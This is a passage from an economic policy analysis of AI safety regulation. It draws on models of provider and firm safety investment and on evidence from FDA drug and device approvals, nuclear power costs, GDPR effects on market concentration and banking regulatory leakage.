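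In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several competing firms. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training. Competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it bears the whole cost of safety work that helps every customer and gets back only part of the benefit through fees. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

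Audits and fines can correct this. An audit can require the provider or the firms to meet a minimum level of safety, and higher fines for accidents make preventing them more worthwhile. Tsoy finds that minimum standards either raise total safety investment or leave it unchanged, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that they can backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares first, so the AI model's maker can spend less on safety without receiving a smaller share. In Tsoy's, the provider invests before it negotiates, and a customer facing a large safety bill will pay less for the AI model.

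Strict rules can still slow adoption, because they reduce the profit from using AI. Suppose AI would save a firm $26,000 a year before safety costs. With k units of safety work, accidents cost the firm $100,000 ÷ k and the work costs $1,000 × k. Without a rule, the firm chooses 10 units, spends $20,000 in total and keeps $6,000. If a rule requires 20 units, the firm spends $25,000 and still gains $1,000. If the rule requires 25 units, the firm would spend $29,000, so it is better off without AI.

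Whether the rule reduced harm depends on what that firm does next. If it goes back to human staff, it avoids AI accidents but loses the savings from using AI. If it runs an open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover, some of the harm moves to that model. Tsoy finds that total safety investment is generally lower when a firm uses an open-weight model, because the firm no longer benefits from the provider's safety work.

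Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main target of the frontier AI laws. A travel agency will pay to avoid angry customers, but it has little reason to pay to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a market failure because many potential harms fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them. Market incentives are therefore probably weakest for the harms that frontier safety rules are meant to prevent.

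### The quantities that evidence must supply

Judging a real rule requires estimates of d, L, u relative to h, and h − h′. The break-even rate is quite sensitive to all of them except L, which is the number to compare with it. Starting from the rule that makes regulated activity 20 percent safer, changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even leakage rate |
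|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| Regulated firms lose 5 units of activity, not 10 | 133% |
| Regulated firms lose 20 units | 53% |
| Unregulated firms cause harm of 1.5 per unit, not 3 | 160% |
| Unregulated firms cause harm of 6 per unit | 40% |
| The rule makes regulated activity 10% safer, not 20% | 57% |

Delayed releases and products withheld from a market give some idea of d, the activity that regulated firms lose. They count only to the extent that the rule caused them, since developers also delay models for commercial reasons.

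L is harder to observe because researchers have to find out where the customers who left went and whether they would have left anyway. Leakage rates measured in other industries offer a rough starting point for estimating it.

Safety tests and companies' conduct can indicate how u compares with h. The relevant u is the harm from the activity that moves. If a rule makes careful models refuse more requests, the people who leave may be the ones with the most dangerous requests, and the average harm from an unregulated model's users would then be a poor estimate of u. u may also change if one developer's caution makes its rivals more or less careful.

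The safety gain, h − h′, is easy to overestimate because a company can satisfy a rule on paper without reducing much harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls this proxy compliance. In its model, an AI vendor provides exactly as much documentation as buyers or certifiers require, because disclosing more would only make its failures easier to punish. How much the vendor does to prevent harm depends on how likely it is to be caught doing too little. Customers could catch it, but they have less reason to check if switching vendors would be expensive.

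In their illustrative example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37 percent when customers are locked in and there are no independent audits. Making it easier to switch vendors lowers it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits eliminates it. The documentation requirement is the same in every case. The percentages are invented, but the mechanism suggests that Illinois's independent audits could reduce harm more than disclosure alone, provided auditors have real access and regulators act on what they find. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can also become proxy compliance when the auditor and the company both benefit from merely looking rigorous.

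## Did safety rules slow other technologies?

Rules that require approval before sale have delayed new drugs and high-risk medical devices in the United States and probably kept some off the market altogether. The evidence on nuclear power is weaker, because safety rules were one of many reasons reactors became more expensive.

Safety rules can delay a product because the trials they require take time, or because the regulator has too few staff or hasn't decided what evidence to ask for. A longer trial may reveal that the product doesn't work, whereas nobody learns anything while an application waits in a queue.

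### New drugs after 1962

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938. At first, a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't reject it within sixty days. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the FDA control over human trials and effectively ended automatic approval.

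The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, counted 233 drugs with a new active compound introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. By one estimate they cite, the cost of developing such a drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972.

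In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much of the decline the amendments had caused. He first estimated how the supply of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions. He then used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was much lower, and he attributed the entire gap to the amendments.

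As Grabowski and colleagues pointed out, this method also blames the law for anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962. They discuss several other possible causes:

- Researchers may have already found the easiest drugs. The FDA's commissioner noted that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany.
- Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
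- Toxicology had advanced, and companies might have paid for the better tests anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. That spending would not count as a compliance cost.

Peltzman found evidence against the FDA's initial argument that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Using ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, he found that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If the ratings were right, the law reduced the supply of useful drugs about as much as the supply of useless ones. But the ratings don't measure how many injuries the FDA prevented by supervising human trials.

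The amendments demanded more evidence and removed the sixty-day deadline at the same time, so we can't tell from the decline which change caused more delay. By the mid-1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", as American companies increasingly launched new drugs abroad before trying to sell them at home. According to Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, drug innovation also became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

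### Paying for faster drug reviews

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) gives better evidence of delay caused by the regulator. Approvals had fallen behind because the FDA lacked staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008). Under PDUFA, drug companies paid fees that helped fund the agency's reviews, and the FDA agreed to work faster. Companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

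The benefits of faster access to drugs under PDUFA probably exceeded the harm, at least in the early years. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated economic gains equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. They call this an extreme upper bound because it assumes that PDUFA caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

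The true loss could still be higher, because some dangers take years to appear. Clinical Research News' *PDUFA and the Increase in Drug Withdrawals* (2014) describes a later study of 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. Of the drugs approved after PDUFA, 26.7 percent were withdrawn or received a black box warning, the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 21.2 percent of earlier drugs. Half of the black box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Study suggests that PDUFA's expedited process encourages approval of dangerous drugs*. Philipson and colleagues published their estimate only 13 years after the law passed, and they didn't count harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

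The increase is about one extra drug in 18, and PDUFA may not have caused all of it. For example, the FDA could have become quicker to issue warnings. But companies tested their drugs on more patients after 1992, which should have exposed more problems before approval.

Review deadlines may have harmed drug safety more than extra reviewers did. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved shortly before a deadline were 5.5 times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times more likely to receive a black box warning, according to Insurance Journal. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure rests on few cases. But if the pattern is real, a government that wants faster reviews should be more willing to hire staff than to impose a strict time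 limit.

The evidence on both sides is limited. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* says the evidence on the FDA's own policies is too poor to get a drug approved.

Delay can also expose patients to other risks. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA should count the unsafe or ineffective treatments that people use while waiting for an approved one. He found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The case for speed was unusually strong because a pandemic was killing people and shutting down economies during the review.

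### Why the first medical device waits longest

The FDA has regulated medical devices since 1976 and divides them into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

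Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 high-risk devices that the FDA approved over three decades. The first device in a product category spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than the next company's device. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, gives the same estimate. Stern calculated that such a delay would cost at least $6.7 million in tied-up capital, or about 7 percent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

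Stern found little evidence that the first device in a category faces a longer review because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. It later created new product categories for redesigned versions, and the first device in each one still faced a longer review, even though the agency already knew the technology.

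Stern found the same pattern across heart devices. Devices that were first in an administrative category took about seven months longer, but being first to use a type of technology made no statistically detectable difference. She compared only eight types of technology, so she could have missed a delay of several months.

Unclear requirements seem to explain more of the wait. In 2002, the FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent, a tube that holds an artery open. It had approved four of these stents by the time it published its criteria for judging them in 2008. Stern studied this guidance and three other sets for heart devices, and estimated that publishing the criteria shortened reviews by 6.1 months, or 41 percent.

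Only 15 of the 64 devices in that comparison came after the guidance, so the exact figure is uncertain. The FDA may also have written guidance for devices it was already learning to review faster. Stern tried to allow for this by comparing those devices with similar ones that had no guidance, and still found a large reduction.

Stern's figures begin when a company submits its application, so they leave out the time spent on trials beforehand. Unclear requirements can lengthen the trial stage too, because a company may run the wrong trial. Stern cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that its device for enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

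An unclear rule can cause more delay than a strict one. Suppose a regulator is equally likely to accept a one-year trial or insist on a three-year trial. A company that starts with the short trial will finish in one year if the regulator accepts it and in four if it doesn't, for an average of 2.5 years. If the regulator announced its choice in advance, the average would be two years, and no company would need more than three.

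Uncertainty can also discourage companies from starting at all. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* calls this one of the most consistent findings in research on regulation, especially for small firms. A company that can't recover its investment may sensibly wait until it knows the rules. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* reports that uncertainty about the FDA's approach to nanomedicine slowed the move from research to practical applications, particularly on emerging topics.

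### When longer trials are worth the wait

Coronary stents show that delay caused by evidence requirements can be worthwhile. European rules required companies to show that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) used this difference to study the stents hospitals bought between 2004 and 2013.

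| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to doctors, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Products with a published clinical trial | 85% of FDA-approved stents | 20% of stents sold only in the EU |
| Average patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 |
| Arrival of stents sold in both places | 10 months later | First |

Most of the ten-month lag probably came from the trials, since recruiting the extra patients took about nine months. Stents that never reached the United States made up 81 percent of those on sale in Europe, but only 23 percent of those that European doctors used.

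While a stent was in a US trial, European doctors gradually used it more, and their use became less erratic. Neither happened with stents that weren't in US trials. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors were learning from the trial results, and that European patients benefited from tests that American rules required.

They then estimated how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit, after counting the cost of trials and the harm of waiting. The best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, and the US standard was statistically indistinguishable from that policy. The result covers only tests of effectiveness for one type of device. Europe and the US both already required evidence of safety, so the comparison can't show what would happen without that requirement.

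European doctors learned almost nothing about the stents from using them, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared. If monitoring after sale were as informative as a trial, regulators could approve products sooner. Grennan and Town estimated that total benefits would rise by 15 to 18 percent in the extreme case where this monitoring cost nothing extra.

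The EU has since tightened its device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, claims that the resulting delays reduced innovation relied largely on manufacturers' reports until recently. The review describes a 2026 economic model in which longer assessments use up part of a device's patent life. In that model, extending patents on high-risk devices by three years would increase efforts to develop devices for the EU by about 13 percent.

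### Relaxing the rules for familiar devices

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class after years of use. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared these devices with similar ones whose class didn't change. In a survey he cites, getting a Class III device through the FDA cost $75 million on average, compared with $24 million and a ten-month delay for Class II, which suggests how much a company could save when its device moves down a class.

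| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by 62%, but not significant in Rogers's preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Rose by 600% in FDA submissions | Rose by 72% in patent filings |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalisations | Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% |

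The 600 percent increase started from a small base. Before the change, a new firm entered each product category about once every ten years, so the increase amounts to six more firms per decade. Patents are a firmer sign of innovation because each category already had about eight a year. Rogers also found that other inventors cited the later patents more often, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones.

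Surprisingly, devices became safer after moving to Class I. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, complying with Class II rules often protected a manufacturer in court, and companies lost that protection when the FDA lifted the rules. Large companies, which had more to lose, then improved safety more than small ones that could escape a large claim through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such protection to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

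The results don't show that the FDA could safely relax its rules for every device, because it chose types with relatively low risk for their class, and only 12 of them moved from Class III to Class II in the main analysis. Rogers estimated that a move from Class III to Class II stopped worsening safety only once a type of device had existed for about 30 years, and a move from Class II to Class I only after about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, but they suggest that early testing is most useful while people are still discovering how a technology fails.

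Moving to a lower class reduces both the required evidence and the time in review, so Rogers's results can't separate their effects. Together with Stern's findings, the results suggest that a regulator could publish clear criteria early and relax its evidence requirements once the dangers were well understood.

### Nuclear power

Safety rules explain some of the rise in the cost of American nuclear plants, but probably not most of it. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study of five decades of construction, attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which is designed to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part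 of that.

Builders also failed to become more efficient with practice. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first. According to MIT News, they concluded that safety regulation was one of many causes.

It is hard to say exactly how much of the cost came from regulation. Some supervisors, for instance, may have spent their time checking that work met the safety rules. The cost of a rule also depends on when the regulator imposes it. Thicker concrete adds a fairly predictable amount if the regulator requires it before construction starts. If the requirement comes halfway through, the builder may have to redo finished work while paying interest on a plant that can't yet sell electricity.

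The safety gained is even harder to measure, because severe accidents are rare. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. A country with 100 reactors would expect one accident a century. A rule that halved the risk would reduce that to one every two centuries, and nobody could confirm the improvement by counting accidents over a few decades.

Utilities that cancelled nuclear plants still had to supply electricity, and much of it came from coal and later from natural gas. Coal smoke kills people even when a power station is working normally, so a rule that made reactors safer could have increased total deaths if it led utilities to burn more coal. But utilities also cancelled plants because demand grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive, so safety rules were responsible for only some of the extra coal use.

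### How closely these industries resemble AI

AI models have a much shorter commercial life than drugs, medical devices or power plants. According to Stern, the first high-risk medical device of its kind had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years. A 7.2-month delay equalled about 16 percent of that period. The same delay could eliminate the entire lead of an AI model that would have led the market for six months, although its developer could keep selling the previous model.

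The slowdown in new drugs after 1962 is poor evidence about the effects of the state AI laws, because those laws require disclosure rather than approval. The slowdown is more relevant to an approval law like the proposed MONITOR Act.

Under such a law, the regulator would face a problem similar to the one Stern found in medical devices. Each frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and the regulator would have little experience judging them. If it didn't publish its criteria in advance, developers could wait months even when their models were safe. It would also have to decide which updates need a new approval, because developers change AI models after release far more often than drug companies change a drug's formula.

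AI developers could learn about some harms faster than stent makers did. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and change the model within days. Monitoring after release could therefore replace some testing for common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, if companies looked for them and reported what they found. It would work less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies or see how people use them.

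For catastrophic risks, AI is closer to nuclear power than to simple medical devices. A regulator can't wait for accident statistics to show whether a model is safe, and lawsuits offer less protection than they did for those devices, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Frontier AI is also far younger than the devices that became safer under lighter rules. Rogers's results therefore give little support for skipping tests of dangerous capabilities, though Stern's give developers good reason to ask for clear criteria before testing begins.

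## Did compliance costs favour large firms in other industries?

Compliance costs have favoured large firms in several industries, though the advantage was sometimes small or faded within a year. The most closely studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Soon after enforcement began in 2018, websites dropped many of their small technology suppliers and mostly kept Google. Most of that change had disappeared by the end of the year.

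The GDPR covers any organisation that targets people in the EU and handles their personal data, wherever it is based. Organisations must limit the data they collect, often ask for consent, and let people see or delete what is held about them. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

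### Why the same rule can cost a small firm more

A large firm can afford specialists that a small firm can't, because fixed costs take a smaller share of its revenue. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) reports that Facebook added about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the GDPR. Few of its competitors could have done the same.

Lawyers also help a firm find the cheapest lawful way to keep selling its product. A small firm that doesn't understand a rule may give up instead. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers, and 36 percent said they didn't know enough about the details of the GDPR. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One developer had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was so unclear.

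Business customers can add to large firms' advantage. A website that might be held responsible for how its suppliers handle visitors' data may prefer a well-known supplier, even if a smaller one is just as careful. This preference could favour the large supplier even if compliance cost both nothing.

But having more lawyers doesn't always make a rule cheaper. Liu (2024), in *Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms*, studied 2,371 American companies over seven years. After the GDPR, those with larger legal departments cut their data processing by 11 percent relative to the others, and their sales fell by 1.2 percent. Their lawyers may have made them comply more fully, while companies with less legal advice carried on much as before.

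### Websites dropped small suppliers and kept Google

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos or count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular sites used during 2018. They made their connection appear to come from France so that the sites would treat them as EU visitors.

One week after enforcement began, the average site had dropped about two of its 14.5 vendors. Google's share of connections between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google.

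Johnson and colleagues measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares. Ten vendors with 10 percent each would score 1,000, and a monopoly 10,000. The score for all vendors rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Both scores are low because Johnson and colleagues counted all types of vendor as one market. Without Google and Facebook, the score would have fallen by 6 percent, so these two companies account for the whole increase.

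The GDPR raised Google's market share in the short run even though Google lost customers, because its competitors lost more. The share of the sites using Google Analytics, which counts a site's visitors, fell from 78.3 percent to 72.0 percent.

Site owners chose the vendors, and hardly any sites showed visitors a list of them. Concentration also rose by 25 points both at sites that used a tool for asking consent and at sites that didn't. So large firms probably didn't benefit mainly for the reason economists had predicted, which was that internet users would more readily consent to companies they recognised. Owners may have trusted Google to comply, or they may have earned more from its advertising. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because in 2018 Google had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent, which made Google harder to use lawfully.

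Sites with a small share of EU visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the EU bases fines on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors earned little from them but risked the same percentage of its total revenue as other sites.

Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising:

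| Change from before enforcement | After one week | After 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per site, all types | −14% | No clear change |
| Vendors per site, advertising | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all types | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising | +25% | +6% |

The last column may understate the lasting effect, because vendor use had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the GDPR. If that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by the end of 2018.

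The advantage to Google may also have faded because sites stopped taking the law so seriously. EU regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined nobody in it until the end of 2020. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*, quotes a review by the economists Avi Goldfarb and Verina Que, who saw some evidence that the law's effect on market concentration and its protection of consumers had declined together.

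Other studies of websites also found that large firms did better. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* followed more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and found that Google gained market share while most vendors lost it, even though many of the sites served people outside the EU. Schmitt, Miller and Skiera, in one of the 31 studies that Yun reviews, estimated that smaller websites lost 10 to 21 percent of their visits after the GDPR, while more popular ones lost 2 to 9 percent.

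### Fewer new apps and less money for start-ups

A rule can also protect established firms by discouraging new ones, which is harder to see than a change in market share. Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

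The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so their departure did little to help the larger apps that stayed. The apps that were never launched could matter more, because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the apps that disappeared. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first large purge of outdated ones. Over 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, more than a month before GDPR enforcement began. Apple's App Store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR, roughly continuing an earlier decline.

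Their objection greatly weakens the evidence that the GDPR drove apps out. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison, and developers in the EU withdrew apps at about the same rate as developers in six countries outside it. They point out that the apps that left had received fewer updates and were more likely to ask for sensitive data. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, which would have produced the same pattern.

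The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which had no such purge. The decline began before enforcement, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law or because both stores were already full of similar apps. Neither paper measured how much large developers gained.

Investors also became more cautious about young European companies. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture investment in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world. After enforcement began in May 2018, European technology ventures completed fewer deals and raised less money than ventures elsewhere. The decline was sharpest for newer companies and for those that relied on data or sold to consumers. It was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016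 and May 2018.

An established company can pay for compliance out of its sales, but a start-up often needs an investor's money. American investors are especially important in Europe, where venture investment has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP, compared with 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. The think tank ITIF (2025) reports that a later study of nearly 100,000 deals found a 21 percent fall in the number of EU deals led by US investors, relative to deals in the United States. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors less often led a group of investors or invested alone. This could deprive a start-up of advice as well as money, because the lead investor usually does most of the work of judging and organising a deal.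 The data end in 2019, so they don't cover any later recovery in investment.

### How much profit did firms lose?

The most widely quoted estimate of the GDPR's cost is probably too high. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that the law reduced the profits of companies that sold to the EU by 8 percent on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while large ones had no statistically significant loss. These figures come from the working paper, and the published version reached a different result.

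In the published version, Frey and Presidente counted only sales to households, since the GDPR protects personal data and affects trade between businesses much less. They also left European companies out of their main analysis, so that a general slowdown in Europe wouldn't look like an effect of the law. They found no significant effect on profits across all industries, but profits fell by 2.1 percent at technology companies highly exposed to EU consumers. Those companies' sales didn't change.

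Spending patterns suggest most of the cost was temporary. Wage bills and one-off expenses rose, but ordinary operating expenses didn't. Profits began to fall in 2017, as companies prepared for the law, and the effect was no longer statistically significant from 2019. The 2019 data cover only about half as many companies as earlier years, though, so a small continuing loss would be hard to detect.

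The published version still suggests that small firms suffered more, but less clearly. The result depends on how Frey and Presidente measured size:

- By number of employees, small firms' profits fell by about 2 percentage points more than large firms' profits.
- By total assets, small firms had a significant loss and large firms didn't.
- By sales, there was no difference.

Their database contains relatively few small companies, and every company in it holds patents. A corner shop or a three-person start-up could have had a very different experience.

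Some of the GDPR's costs grew with the amount of data a firm used. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to estimate that the law raised the cost of data by about 20 percent on average. Unlike a fixed fee, this kind of cost rises roughly in proportion to the data a company stores, so it doesn't favour large companies unless they find it easier to manage with less data.

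### The French regulator's reply

CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French authority that enforces the GDPR, responds to this research by pointing out that most of the studies concern digital businesses, especially advertising technology. These businesses depend on personal data more than almost any others, so applying the results to manufacturing or traditional services would overstate the cost of compliance. Frey and Presidente's published results partly support this. They found no significant loss when they tested manufacturing and mining separately, but companies that relied on technology imported from the EU did lose profits, probably because their suppliers passed on some of the cost.

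CNIL also objects that researchers have mostly measured costs to firms and rarely measured benefits to anyone. It cites a survey-based estimate that British consumers would value more control over their data at £1.1 billion a year. The few findings on benefits are mixed, however. Yun describes a German study in which Bauer and colleagues expected the GDPR to increase trust in companies that collect data but found no effect.

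Some critics of the GDPR say that it is expensive, and others say that regulators barely enforce it. Both can be true in the same country at the same time if some firms comply and others don't, although CNIL writes that they can't. The firms that comply then bear the cost and also lose business to those that ignore the rule, which is one way that weak enforcement could help less careful firms.

CNIL has an interest in defending the law, but it accepts that large companies find compliance easier and asks whether regulators should therefore treat large and small firms differently. Independent researchers share some of its caution. *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review by Johnson (2023), who also co-wrote the website study, concludes that most papers found harm to firms but some didn't. Researchers also struggled to find unaffected companies for comparison, because the GDPR changed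 how firms behaved far outside Europe.

### Drug companies and compliance staff

The GDPR requires firms to change their data practices, but most don't need permission before they sell a product. Small firms may suffer more when a rule requires years of expensive trials. Thomas (1990) found in *Regulation and Firm Size* that the stricter American drug rules that followed the 1962 amendments severely reduced the research productivity of small companies. Large companies' research productivity fell moderately, but they made up for it with higher sales because they had fewer competitors.

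The large drug companies therefore benefited, whereas even Google's most popular services lost customers in the first week of the GDPR. One likely reason is that a small drug company can't sell anything until it has paid for its trials. A small website vendor could keep selling while it worked out how to comply, and could win back customers once they became less nervous.

Across the American economy, mid-sized workplaces spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance staff. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), estimated this share for 2002 to 2014 from data on employees' occupations and tasks. The average was 1.34 percent. The share rose with the size of the workplace until about 500 employees, then fell.

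Economies of scale can explain why the share falls among the largest employers, but not why it is low among the smallest. Small employers may be exempt from many rules, or may ignore rules that nobody checks. Their owners may also do the paperwork themselves instead of hiring specialists, and that time wouldn't be counted as compliance work. Medium-sized employers seem to be worst off, because they must follow most of the rules but can't spread the cost as widely as the largest employers can.

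### When a size exemption helps, and when it keeps firms small

Governments often exempt small firms from rules to spare them fixed costs, but this can discourage firms from growing past the size limit. In France, many labour rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), found that companies just below this limit were much less likely to innovate and responded less when demand for their products rose. The economists estimated that the rules reduced total innovation in France by more than 5 percent.

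Suppose a company has 49 employees, and each additional employee would raise its yearly profit by €5,000. Reaching 50 employees would bring new duties that cost €100,000 a year.

| Size the company could reach | Extra profit without the duties | Extra profit with the duties |
|---|---|---|
| 60 employees | €55,000 | −€45,000 |
| 69 employees | €100,000 | €0 |
| 200 employees | €755,000 | €655,000 |

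A company that could grow to 60 employees is better off staying at 49, so it has little reason to develop a slightly better product, but one with an idea that could take it to 200 will still go ahead. This fits Aghion and colleagues' finding that the French rules discouraged small improvements but not radical inventions.

The problem comes from the sudden jump in cost. If the duties instead cost €2,000 a year for each employee above 49, growing to 60 would still add €33,000 to the company's profit. A government can also reduce the jump by phasing in duties over several years or starting with the cheapest ones. It can also set the limit at a size few firms are likely to be near, although that is difficult in a fast-growing industry.

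An exemption is most useful when a rule's costs are largely fixed and the exempt firms cause little of the harm. If small firms cause just as much harm per customer, exempting them protects competition but reduces safety. It would then be better to lower the fixed cost for everyone. A regulator could publish clear guidance, standard forms and free tests, so that a small firm wouldn't need its own lawyers to work out what to do. Lawmakers face the same choice when they set size limits in AI laws.

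An exemption also does little to help a small supplier whose customers have to comply themselves. A hospital that is responsible for every company handling its patients' data may avoid an exempt supplier because nobody has checked it. A cheap, voluntary certificate might help that supplier more than an exemption, because the supplier could use it to show customers that it was as careful as a larger competitor.

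## Did rules in other industries push activity to less regulated firms and places?

Rules on banks, factories and cryptocurrency miners have pushed some activity to less regulated firms and places. In most cases that economists have measured, this leakage offset between a few percent and about a third of the reduction where the rules applied. It was higher in banking and cryptocurrency mining than in most manufacturing, probably because loans and computers are easier to move than factories.

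The firms that gained the activity weren't always less careful. American mortgages moved from banks to lenders whose customers defaulted only slightly more often, but some Bitcoin miners moved to Kazakhstan, where the coal is unusually dirty.

### British banks and foreign branches

The best measurement comes from British banking. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it supervised. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, so a higher ratio makes a bank safer but its lending more expensive. The minimums ranged from 8 to 23 percent of a bank's risk-adjusted assets and averaged 11 percent.

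Foreign banks could avoid these requirements by operating in Britain through a branch, which is legally part of the parent bank, instead of a subsidiary, which is a separate British company. Branches followed their home country's rules, which typically required only 8 percent.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared 104 regulated banks with 173 foreign branches. When the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) raised a bank's minimum capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The higher requirement probably caused most of this drop, because the FSA based its decisions mainly on how a bank was organised and how it reported its risks, and changes in bad loans didn't predict changes in the requirement.

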